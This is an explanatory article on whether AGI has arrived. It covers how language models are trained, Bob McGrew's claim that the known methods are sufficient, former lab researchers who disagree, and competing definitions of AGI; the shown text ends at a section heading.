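# Has AGI been reached? The claim that pre-training, post-training and reasoning are enough, and the dispute over definitions

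## How current AI systems are trained, and two claims about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the breadth and level of human ability, though no definition is agreed. In June 2025 Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, said in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that researchers had already found the fundamental concepts needed for ever more intelligent machines. People often retell this as a claim that AGI is already here, but he did not say that.

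Some of the confusion comes from how the claim was presented. The title mentions AGI, and so does the interviewer's introduction, preserved in a copy of the transcript, *OpenAI’s former Head of Research, Bob McGrew*. McGrew himself spoke more loosely of what it takes to create "more and more intelligence", and added that by 2030 or 2035 this might be AGI or might be something different. The list of ingredients also changed during the conversation. The interviewer named pre-training, post-training and reasoning, while McGrew named transformers, large-scale pre-training, reasoning and a growing ability to handle images and other kinds of data. Knowing how developers build a model helps clarify what each list includes and omits.

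### One multiplication, from pre-training to tool use

A model that can answer "What is 983 × 43?" (42,269) starts out as a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training repeatedly changes these strengths, called weights, by small amounts to move the network's output closer to a target. Most leading models use a network design called the transformer, whose distinguishing part is the attention mechanism. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this mechanism as a way of concentrating on the most relevant parts of the input, such as the words that matter most to the meaning of a sentence.

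Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computation. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to maximise, averaged over all the texts in the collection:

J(θ) = Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the weights and xₜ for the token at position t. If a page in the collection contains the line "983 × 43 = 42269" and the network gave those digits a low probability, J is low, and the next adjustment of the weights raises J. But very few pages contain that line. The network can learn from the other pages roughly what the answer should look like, for example that it should have five digits and end in a 9. McGrew calls this an intuitive sense of how to answer.

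*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents every training stage of a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has about 375 billion weights and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. OpenAI does not publish such figures for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, but the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark as saying that the company pre-trained it on more than 100,000 graphics processors, for the first time at its site in Texas.

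Why is a feel for the answer not enough? The arithmetic itself shows it. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the digits of a product as follows, counting positions from the right and starting at zero:

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

The a's and b's are the digits of the two numbers, c is a digit of the answer and r is the carry. To get the hundreds digit of 983 × 43, we add 8 × 4, 9 × 3 and the 3 carried from the tens column, which gives 62. The digit is 2, and the 6 carries to the thousands. The leading 4 of the answer, 42,269, depends on that 6, which in turn depends on the columns to the right, but a model that answers straight away has to output the 4 first.

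Bai and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. When trained only on questions and answers, the networks got fewer than 1% right, and going from two layers to twelve made no difference. The same small design reached 100% when the training examples initially included the intermediate sums, which the researchers then removed a few at a time. It also reached 100% without any written steps when they added a training signal for the running sum. So the transformer could represent multiplication, but ordinary training on answers had failed to teach it how.

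Another shortcoming of a network fresh from pre-training is that it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is 983 × 43?", it might well produce a second exam question, because exam questions tend to come in lists. Post-training addresses this, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the network pairs of instructions and good responses and apply the same next-token calculation as before, but count only the tokens of the response. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and developers commonly train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) also describes direct preference optimisation, a shortcut that uses the preferred and rejected answers directly, without a reward model. For the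 multiplication, post-training affects whether the reply is curt or chatty and whether it shows the working, but preference scoring includes no check that the answer is correct.

Reinforcement learning on verifiable answers, the technique behind what people now call reasoning, checks the digits. The model makes many attempts at 983 × 43, each time writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Here the chain of thought might split the problem into 983 × 40 = 39,320 and 983 × 3 = 2,949, then add the results. A program compares each final answer with 42,269, and training makes the sequences that ended correctly more probable and the others less so. Nobody has to supply the intermediate steps. McGrew thinks this matters a great deal because people mostly write down the finished product and not the thinking that led to it, so the model had to find useful chains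 of thought for itself. For code, the checker is a set of tests that the model's code must pass.

A long chain of thought contains many tokens, so it takes extra computation every time somebody uses the model. Written steps also help only if each one is small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) records a very small model working on this same product after training on worked examples. The model correctly gave 900 × 40 as 36,000 and 900 × 3 as 2,700, but its final answer, 43,992, was wrong. It made the mistake in the addition, where the format of the examples required it to add as many as nine numbers at once.

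A simpler solution is to let the model use a calculator. With tool use, the model writes a line of code during its chain of thought, other software runs the code and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, could not do this when it was released in September 2024, but o3 could in April 2025. Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that multiply large numbers correctly may be relying on tools, so a correct answer from one of them is weak evidence of what the model can do without tools.

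### Where one stage ends and the next begins

In practice, the stages are less distinct. Nearly 17% of the K2-Horizon pre-training collection consists of worked solutions with explicit reasoning, which other models generated and the developers mostly did not check. The developers defend leaving the errors in because each token is a training label for the text before it, so a solution containing "2+2=5" has one wrong label and perhaps thousands of right ones. Between pre-training and post-training, they added a "mid-training" stage on 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, including long documents and records of software agents at work. After this stage, before any reinforcement learning, the largest model scored 92.5% on the 2026 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Four rival open models that had completed their full post-training scored between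 85.8% and 91.8% in the same comparison.

Developers also reuse material from later training stages in earlier ones. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful solutions from early reinforcement-learning runs to the examples for supervised fine-tuning. A quarter of the fine-tuning tokens for the Arabic-centred models in *Jais 3* (2026) came from K2-Horizon's mid-training data. Much less is public about the leading companies' training, but OpenAI reports that its work on Astra's alignment (how well the model behaves as its developers intend) ranged from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning.

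These stages overlap, so writers divide them differently. *Who Put the I in AI?* describes two phases "that share almost nothing beyond the weights", which is hard to reconcile with the recipes above. *Rufus-Air* (2026) lists eight stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning for reasoning, for coding and for tool use. Bengio and colleagues also put reasoning training under post-training. McGrew treats the two as separate. He considers post-training to be about a model's personality and leaves it off his list of essentials.

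Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used. At about the same time, McGrew said that the quick gains were in reasoning. The two accounts differ mostly in how they classify the sources of progress. Someone who says that "pre-training and post-training" are enough may have exactly the same techniques in mind as someone who names reasoning separately.

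### Sufficiency and arrival

McGrew's remark is a version of what we can call the sufficiency claim, which is that scaling up and refining known methods is enough to produce AGI. The arrival claim is that some existing system is AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, made this claim in September 2026.

The claim that current methods are enough to reach AGI and the claim that AGI already exists can each be true without the other. Suppose today's methods will produce a machine able to do any office job, but only after ten more years of engineering and larger data centres. Then the sufficiency claim is true, but anyone who says in 2026 that such a machine exists is wrong. If progress instead stopped permanently tomorrow, the systems of 2026 might still meet a lenient definition of AGI. *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, by the novelist Robin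 Sloan (2026), bases its case on generality alone, and a February 2026 post, *AGI is here*, sets criteria such as being able to think, plan and achieve goals. By standards like these, AGI could have arrived even if current methods lead no further and never produce a machine that can do any office job.

The second example depends on a change of definition. Under a fixed definition, if AGI has been reached, then known methods were enough to build it, unless the system contains some new, unpublished ingredient. In practice, people can accept one claim and doubt the other because those who make the claims tend to have different machines in mind. Benjamin Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that present systems count as "emerging" AGI on a Google DeepMind scale but fall short of "competent" AGI. Someone using that scale can say that AGI has arrived at the lower level and still doubt that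 known methods will reach the higher one.

The sufficiency claim also has a weakness in the word "known", because almost any advance can be described as a refinement of something older. Much of the argument therefore concerns continual learning, the ability to keep learning lastingly from experience after training has ended, as a person does on the job. A released model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use it, and its developers keep it current through further fine-tuning or by connecting it to databases. The consultancy Forrester, which holds that AGI is here, concedes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that when Astra learns during a test "the learning dies with the run". McGrew's claim stands if a better database solves this problem, but if the solution requires a different way of training networks, he has missed a fundamental concept.

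For the arrival claim, the difficulty is more often in defining the "system". A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) defines it as everything around the loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. In an extreme case from *LongHarness Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44% on one task with no harness, 10% in one harness and 100% in another. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that the choice of harness changed scores on general tasks by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models it tested, and by 39.2 points for another.

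Current AI systems are jagged, meaning that their ability varies widely across tasks, so it is hard to give a single verdict on whether they are AGI. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that some systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, while leading systems still had difficulty counting the objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors in long tasks. Whether such systems are "human level" depends on whether one judges them by their average ability or their weakest.

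Evidence for one claim can have almost no bearing on the other. Testimony from people who have worked at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, is most useful for judging whether current training methods are enough to reach AGI. These people have seen unpublished experiments, though they may also have a financial stake in the answer. Training experiments bear on the same claim. For instance, they can test whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Disputes over what AGI should mean bear on whether it has been reached, and both sides of those disputes often accept the same facts about the systems.

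Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, can provide evidence on both claims. A single score is evidence about arrival, while a series of scores over several years is evidence about sufficiency, because it shows whether the known methods are still producing gains. Records of real work and research test arrival more directly, especially under definitions that refer to jobs. Interpreting a forecast requires checking which question the forecasters answered. A median date of 2050 implies that most of them reject arrival under the definition they were given, but it leaves sufficiency open, because AGI in 2050 could come from today's methods or from methods not yet invented.

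## What former laboratory researchers have said

McGrew bases his forecast on what he remembers of OpenAI in 2020, when the company had just trained GPT-3 but not yet released it. He told Sequoia Capital that he and a few colleagues, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, looked at the model and found the next steps fairly obvious. They would scale up pre-training to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and add images and other kinds of input until a model could operate a computer. They had also begun to experiment with letting a model compute for longer before it answered, and in 2021 OpenAI started to develop this into what people now call reasoning.

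All of these plans eventually led to products. Two of McGrew's colleagues were working on computer use before Amodei and others left to found Anthropic. One went to Anthropic, which later released a model that could use a computer, and the other built Operator, OpenAI's equivalent. McGrew argues that if people inside OpenAI could see in 2020 the ideas behind the next five years of progress, the ideas behind the next ten are probably visible now.

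When the interviewer asked whether the stool had any more legs, he said no. He thought people looking back from 2035 would find nothing fundamental to add to his three legs (transformers, scaled pre-training and reasoning) and models' growing ability to handle images and other data. He expected the scaling and refinement to be extremely hard. He also said he rather hoped to be wrong, because that would be more fun.

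McGrew left out post-training because he thinks it is a different kind of problem. In pre-training and reasoning, more computation gives more intelligence, and the gains carry over to other subjects, so work on mathematics also improves legal reasoning. Personality doesn't improve this way. Somebody has to decide how the model should behave, and McGrew compares this work to what a person learns from years of dealing with others. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was leading its post-training team when he spoke to the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2024, has described the work similarly. Zhang Yaqi's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", meaning AI that improves itself) reports him as saying in September 2026 that post-training teams need many people because humans must judge how a model should act in countless situations.

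His omission of post-training has got lost in retelling. One summary of the Sequoia Capital episode credits him with the interviewer's list, post-training included.

### Before and after the June 2025 interview

Six months earlier, in December 2024, McGrew had made much the same argument on the investment firm Redpoint's podcast. Wallstreetcn's *Former OpenAI Chief Scientist* (2024) has a machine-translated transcript, though its title is mistaken: McGrew was chief research officer, and Sutskever had been chief scientist. McGrew again said that OpenAI had started thinking in about 2020 about using extra computation when a model is in use. He added that GPT-4 involved no fundamentally new technique compared with GPT-3, and that the difficulty was in the scaling.

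In 2024, Bob McGrew argued that reasoning may be the last fundamental ingredient needed for human-level AI, according to *Lessons from Bob McGrew*, a digest of his interviews. By June 2025 he was a little less cautious, saying he thought no other fundamental ingredients were needed.

He was openly sceptical about AGI itself. He told Redpoint that he found the concept hard to understand and expected no clear turning point, only more and more automation. He imagined people riding to the office in self-driving cars, commanding an army of AIs and finding it all a bit boring. His remark to Sequoia that the result in 2035 might be AGI or something different reflected doubts he had held for some time about the usefulness of the term.

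The December interview also gives some idea of how much work he thinks "refinement" involves. His rule of thumb is that raising a system's reliability from 90% to 99% takes about ten times as much computation and a year or two of work, and that each further nine takes another tenfold increase and another year or two. On that rule, going from 90% to 99.99% would take a thousand times the computation and three to six years, even with no new concepts. Someone can therefore believe that the ideas are complete and still expect a long wait for a machine that can do a job unsupervised.

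McGrew does not seem to have discussed the subject publicly again in 2026. The news about him that year concerns Arda, a company he co-founded. PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Research Chief Aims to Bring AI to Manufacturing* reports that it was raising $70 million at a $700 million valuation. Arda is developing a video model that analyses factory footage so that robots can learn to run the factories, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Former Research Chief Raises $70M to Automate Manufacturing With AI*.

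### How much five years of history can support

McGrew's evidence is one leader's recollection of five years at one company. He names the ideas from 2020 that worked, but to judge OpenAI's foresight we would also need a list of the ideas its researchers believed in at the time and later dropped, which nobody has published. Hindsight also makes a route look shorter than it was. Nobody built anything at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019, but TeamDay's *John Schulman* quotes Schulman as saying that a few people could have done so with full hindsight.

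An earlier starting date gives a very different result. The transformer dates from 2017 and OpenAI's first two GPT models from 2018 and 2019, so anyone who declared the list of fundamental concepts complete in 2016 would have missed two of McGrew's three. Some insiders were confident then, too. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the AI infrastructure company Baseten, recalled in the September 2026 discussion that DeepMind had planned to solve intelligence through games, before the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford turned to predicting the next token of large amounts of text. According to Zhang, O'Neill attributes that leap to a flash of human intuition and thinks that optimising the existing approach would not have produced it.

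It is also debatable whether 2020 to 2025 produced no new concepts. Reasoning, which McGrew counts as fundamental, only just makes the 2020 list if we date it to OpenAI's first experiments. If we date it to the release of o1-preview in September 2024, one of the three concepts on the list was new in that period. *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a short collection of researchers' statements on this question, similarly points out that people who had said at the time of GPT-4 that nothing else was needed would have been wrong, because reasoning models and tool use came later.

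Even if we grant McGrew five years with no new concept, a rough calculation shows how little that settles. Suppose that fundamental ideas arrive at random, and that we start out undecided between two rates, one idea every five years and one every twenty. At a rate of λ ideas per year, the chance of none in t years is

P(none) = e^(−λt)

The probability of five years with no new idea is then 37% at the faster rate and 78% at the slower one. After such a period, we should raise our confidence in the slower rate from 50% to 68%. But the probability that the next ten years will also bring no new idea rises only from 37% to 46%. The two rates are invented, and other rates would give other figures, but five years is a short record for forecasting the next ten.

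McGrew could fairly reply that his argument also rests on how long new ideas spend inside the laboratories before the public sees them, which gives an insider advance notice. That is a better argument than counting the years without a major new idea. By his own dates, about four years passed between the first experiments with extra computation in 2020 and the release of o1-preview. McGrew left OpenAI in the autumn of 2024, so if that delay is typical, he had a good view of the ideas that would matter until about 2028. But his forecast runs to 2035, and he could not have seen an idea that somebody will first have in 2029.

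Researchers can also identify a direction early without knowing whether a particular method will succeed. Computer use was on the 2020 roadmap, yet Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes progress on it as much slower than on coding and mathematics, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item. One explanation it offers is that developers can let a thousand agents attempt the same coding problem in identical copies of the software, but Amazon will detect and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page.

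### What would prove him wrong

The loose meaning of "refinement" is a bigger problem for the forecast than the short record. The forecast is meaningful only if we can name a discovery that would count against it.

McGrew's own choices suggest a standard for what counts as a new fundamental idea. He counts reasoning as fundamental, although reinforcement learning is much older than language models, but treats tool use as an obvious next step. In his account, reasoning let models learn from chains of thought they found themselves, which pre-training text mostly lacked. It also opened a second way of turning computation into intelligence, with its own scaling law. If a later technique similarly added both a new source of learning and a new way to use computation, it would be as new as reasoning was, and McGrew should concede. He should also concede if the best systems of 2035 no longer use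 transformers, since he names the transformer as one of the fundamentals. He could dispute this, because he also described better architectures as the main use of pre-training in 2025.

Continual learning is the most likely test. *Teaching AI to learn*, published in the publication Transformer, explains why it is difficult. A model stores its knowledge in its weights, and training it on something new changes those weights, which can suddenly erase older knowledge. Researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models. Human brains avoid it partly by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which quickly stores new memories in fairly separate groups of neurons, and the neocortex, which changes gradually.

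The simplest solution would leave the weights unchanged and rely on the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, which models can already use. The essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast describes how optimists extend this idea. People often say that a new employee needs six months to become useful, so if six months of work fitted into the context window, the model could learn the job without any change to its weights. McGrew said that better architectures would bring longer context, and his forecast stands if models can learn jobs this way.

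Developers could also retrain more often. O'Neill described how the coding company Cursor checks its model Composer every five hours and deploys the new version if it has improved. Making many small updates, for example for one business or one task, is harder. According to Zhang, O'Neill said that fine-tuning on examples leads to catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of these updates. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves general ability better but adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, said in the same discussion that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, which is why developers go back and train a new base. The participants expected the release cycle to shorten from months to weeks, days and finally hours, at which point they would regard continual learning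 as solved, though this too would be refinement, and very expensive.

McGrew's list of pre-training, post-training and reasoning would prove incomplete if the leading systems of 2035 depended on a different way of learning, such as continual learning from experience, and longer context or faster retraining could not have achieved the same results. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton thinks language models cover only about a quarter of what intelligence involves. He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and expects the cure to come from the thinking that led to the pair's own algorithm, continual backprop.

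None of these has clearly succeeded so far. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be satisfactorily solved in 2026. Forrester complained that what Astra learns during a test disappears when the run ends, which suggests that the problem had not been solved by September of that year.

### Former colleagues who disagree

Jerry Tworek led the work that McGrew regards as the last missing piece. He joined OpenAI in 2019 and built the team behind its reasoning models, o1 and o3. In January 2026 he announced that he was leaving to pursue research that was "hard to do" there, according to NDTV Profit's *'Hard To Do At OpenAI'* (2026).

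Tworek once believed that scaling up reinforcement learning would lead directly to AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, the method turned out less powerful than he had hoped, and he now thinks AGI also needs continual learning and multimodal perception. McGrew also lists multimodality, so the two differ mainly on continual learning. Tworek also finds entirely new architectures more interesting than further work on the transformer.

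Tworek bases this view on watching models fail. When a model gets stuck, a user can paste in the error message or try another prompt, but the model has no good way to update what it knows in response to the failure. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* quotes him as saying that he would not call a system AGI unless it could work its way out of such difficulties. He also thinks that the training process is currently too fragile for continual learning. A training run can collapse unless developers work hard to keep it stable, whereas people rarely become incoherent after hearing something new.

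In Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), Tworek sees basically no limit to how far training can improve a model on the skill it targets, but he doubts how well models do outside what they trained on. Reinforcement learning may still be at an early stage, with broader ability to come with scale, or researchers may need something fundamentally new. He leans towards the second view, but he sees the issue partly as one of efficiency, because laboratories can keep finding weaknesses and adding data to fix them, which works slowly.

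Tworek thinks an idea is missing but expects AGI by 2029, presumably because he expects somebody to find it soon. McGrew, who thinks the concepts are complete, looked to 2030 or 2035 and wasn't sure the term "AGI" would apply even then.

Sutskever was in the room in McGrew's story. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that another age of research was now beginning. Like McGrew, he describes the years after GPT-3 as a time of carrying out existing ideas, but they disagree about whether this can continue. Sutskever thinks systems a hundred times larger would be different, but *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes him as saying "I don't think that's true" about the idea that they would transform what AI can do.

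Sutskever mainly complains that models generalise much worse than people do. He is puzzled that they do so well on tests and then fail at practical tasks, and he suspects that reinforcement learning may be part of the cause. He would not say how his company plans to improve generalisation, so outsiders cannot judge its approach.

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI and a former leader of Tesla's AI team, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Web Directions' *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) summarises his reasons as the cognitive deficits of current models and the limits of reinforcement learning, which he called terrible, although he thought the alternatives were much worse. His estimate points to about 2035, the year in which McGrew expects to look back. Although people often cite Karpathy as a sceptic, he and McGrew could both be right if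 refining the known methods takes ten years. Karpathy gave his estimate before any of the 2026 models existed, so it does not take them into account.

Schulman's position is harder to determine, partly because it has circulated in paraphrase. daily.dev's *ChatGPT co-inventor says chat models were never going to get us to AGI*, published in September 2026, attributes to him the view that chat was the wrong path from the start, but does not quote him. It also implies that he is a researcher at OpenAI, when he is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Even if the paraphrase is accurate, it concerns training a model to be good at conversation and does not establish whether Schulman thinks reinforcement learning on difficult tasks is enough.

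In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers, including Millidge and Schulman, why the world might still have no superintelligence in 2036. Millidge answered that models might never generalise beyond what people build into tests and training environments, and that continual learning might prove impossibly hard, though he thought this unlikely. Schulman agreed and described a cycle he has seen repeatedly, in which a new model amazes people, they declare it AGI, and after a month or so of use it starts to seem dumb. He said each model catches up with people in some respects, but its poor judgement and inability to check its own work still hold users back, so a model that writes far more code than a person does not make its user a hundred times more productive.

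Schulman was giving the best case for slow progress there, not his main forecast. Zhang reports that when asked for a timeline later in the discussion, Schulman thought AI might surpass top human experts at all intellectual work done on a computer in three or four years. The cycle he described is good evidence that excitement on release day is a poor guide to whether AGI has arrived. It is weaker evidence about whether the methods will lead to AGI, because each cycle also produces a better model than the last.

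Vahid Kazemi was a member of OpenAI's technical staff when he posted on X in December 2024 that, in his opinion, the company had already achieved AGI and o1 had made this clearer. He is sometimes listed among former insiders who say that AGI is here, although he had not yet left the company when he wrote the post. He defined AGI as a system better than most people at most tasks, not one better than everyone at everything, and his claim depends almost entirely on that definition. Tworek, who led the development of o1 and knew it at least as well as Kazemi did, does not call it AGI because it cannot learn from its failures.

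### What inside knowledge is worth

People who have worked at frontier laboratories know things that outsiders don't. For example, OpenAI began experimenting with reasoning about four years before the public first saw a reasoning model. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that academic papers had come to seem like rediscoveries of things OpenAI had found long before, and that people outside the frontier laboratories were probably no longer seeing the new ideas about reasoning. When a former research chief says that a technique had much room for improvement, he may be describing results that nobody else can cite.

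This knowledge goes out of date, however. McGrew and Sutskever had both left OpenAI by the end of 2024, so neither had seen from the inside how it trained its 2026 models. Researchers who share inside knowledge can also disagree. McGrew oversaw OpenAI's research while Tworek was building the reasoning models, yet they came to opposite conclusions about whether something is missing. Any unpublished results they both knew therefore cannot have settled the question. They judge differently how far the results will extend, and an outsider can examine that judgement as well as they can.

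Most of these people also have money or reputation at stake, and their opinions usually favor those interests. McGrew said in the interview that he was an investor in and adviser to Distyl, which builds software around other companies' models. Such a business benefits if investors believe that existing models still have much untapped potential. Sutskever and Sutton need backers who believe new research is necessary. Stellar Moments praises Tworek for having no product to sell and no position to defend, but The Decoder reports that he left OpenAI to work on the problem he says stands in the way of AGI.

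Honest researchers would also choose ventures that fit what they already believe, so this pattern doesn't show that they are insincere. But it does mean that McGrew's choice of business is not independent support for his forecast, and the same is true of the others.

The hosts have interests as well. Sequoia is a venture capital firm, and one of its partners asked McGrew during the conversation where he would tell them to invest. That may explain why the title promises AGI when McGrew was so careful about the word. But Sequoia doesn't seem to have invited only people who share his view, since the same podcast later featured Sutton and Javed, who think language models are missing most of intelligence.

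The researchers who speak publicly may not be representative. Patel says he chose his three guests partly because they work at relatively open companies and can therefore talk on the record. Employees of the most secretive laboratories have the most recent knowledge, but they mostly can't speak publicly. Dissenters are probably over-represented among those who have left, because a researcher who thinks the current approach will succeed has a good reason to stay. We therefore can't learn much about what researchers inside the laboratories believe by counting former employees for and against the sufficiency claim. McGrew is a partial exception among those who left, because he still thinks his old employer had the right ideas.

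*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes a 2023 interview in which Sutskever said that optimistic people working on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. His example was his own Tesla, which looked as if it could do everything but was still a long way from being reliable. This bias affects both groups, and it is a stronger reason to lengthen insiders' timelines, including Tworek's 2029, than to doubt their claims about methods.

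Testimony deserves the most weight when it goes against the speaker's own interests. Tworek expected his line of work to lead straight to AGI, but after seeing the results as it grew, he said publicly that it had fallen short of his hopes. He had a new research programme to promote by then, so he had some interest in saying this. But he was admitting disappointment with his own work, whereas McGrew's forecast implies that OpenAI had already found every important idea while he was helping to run its research.

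## Definitions of AGI based on ability

Tworek and Kazemi meant different things by AGI, and people have used the term in different senses from the start.

Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used the term AGI in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He feared that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would let a country multiply its weapons within days, putting pressure on its rivals to start first. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) quotes his definition, under which AGI systems would match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be able to replace a human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.

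The term spread from a different source. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

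The editors wanted a term that contrasted with narrow AI, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly what they meant, but its natural opposite is "weak AI", which Goertzel thought was a needlessly insulting name for Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. "AGI" avoided that question. It also recalled the g factor, the general ability that psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

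*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the book's definition, which requires some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", as well as the ability to solve varied complex problems and to learn to solve problems the system did not know about when it was built. The definition does not use human ability as a standard, and Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point" in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Musser reports that many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman or even conscious AI. But a system's generality is separate from its skill. A pocket calculator is narrow even though it outperforms people at arithmetic, and the first large language models were already general when they were barely articulate.

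### Intelligence without a human yardstick

Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. In 2007 they condensed what they saw as the common element, success at reaching goals in many different environments, into a formula for "universal intelligence":

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. An environment μ gives the agent observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with rewards scaled so that their total never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. The sum, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

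The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Earning 0.9 in an environment with a ten-bit program adds 0.9/1,024, or about 0.0009, to an agent's score. The same reward in an environment that needs twenty bits adds about a thousandth as much. Without such a weighting, the sum over infinitely many environments could be infinite. Legg and Hutter chose this one because it favours simpler hypotheses, as Occam's razor does.

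Nobody can compute Υ, mainly because nobody can compute K. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates an environment. To be sure that K is 1,000, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will run for a very long time without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether such a program will ever finish. If we happen to find a shorter program that works, we can lower our estimate of K, but we can't in general know that we have reached the minimum.

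The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a contrived choice of language can bring any computable agent close to the maximum score, so the formula ranks agents sensibly only if we agree on a sensible language. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists one of the approximations researchers have built, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which tests agents in automatically generated interactive environments. Even a perfect approximation would only rank agents, because the formula has no threshold above which a score counts as general or human-level.

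François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had a different complaint. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can buy it, either with huge amounts of practice data or by building the solution in. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Without its weights and averages, the core of his formula is a ratio:

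generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows before it starts on a task, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the final test differs from anything in that experience. If two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million, a test of skill would score them equally, but Chollet's measure would rate the first far higher.

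Chollet also defined these quantities in terms of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. As a practical substitute, he designed a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle gives a few examples of an unfamiliar rule and assumes only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. The ARC Prize Foundation now runs the tests and, according to AGI Society, warns that a near-perfect score on the latest version would not by itself prove AGI.

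Chollet's ratio is hard to apply to a language model because we have to decide whether pre-training counts as experience. K2-Horizon learned from trillions of tokens before anyone gave it a puzzle. If those tokens count, almost nothing it does afterwards can look efficient. If we take the finished model as the starting point, it may learn a new rule from three examples, which is roughly what a person needs. A person also starts with the benefit of hundreds of millions of years of evolution and a childhood. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human being and would have read far less. By that standard, no model trained on most of the internet could qualify, regardless of its abilities.

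### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

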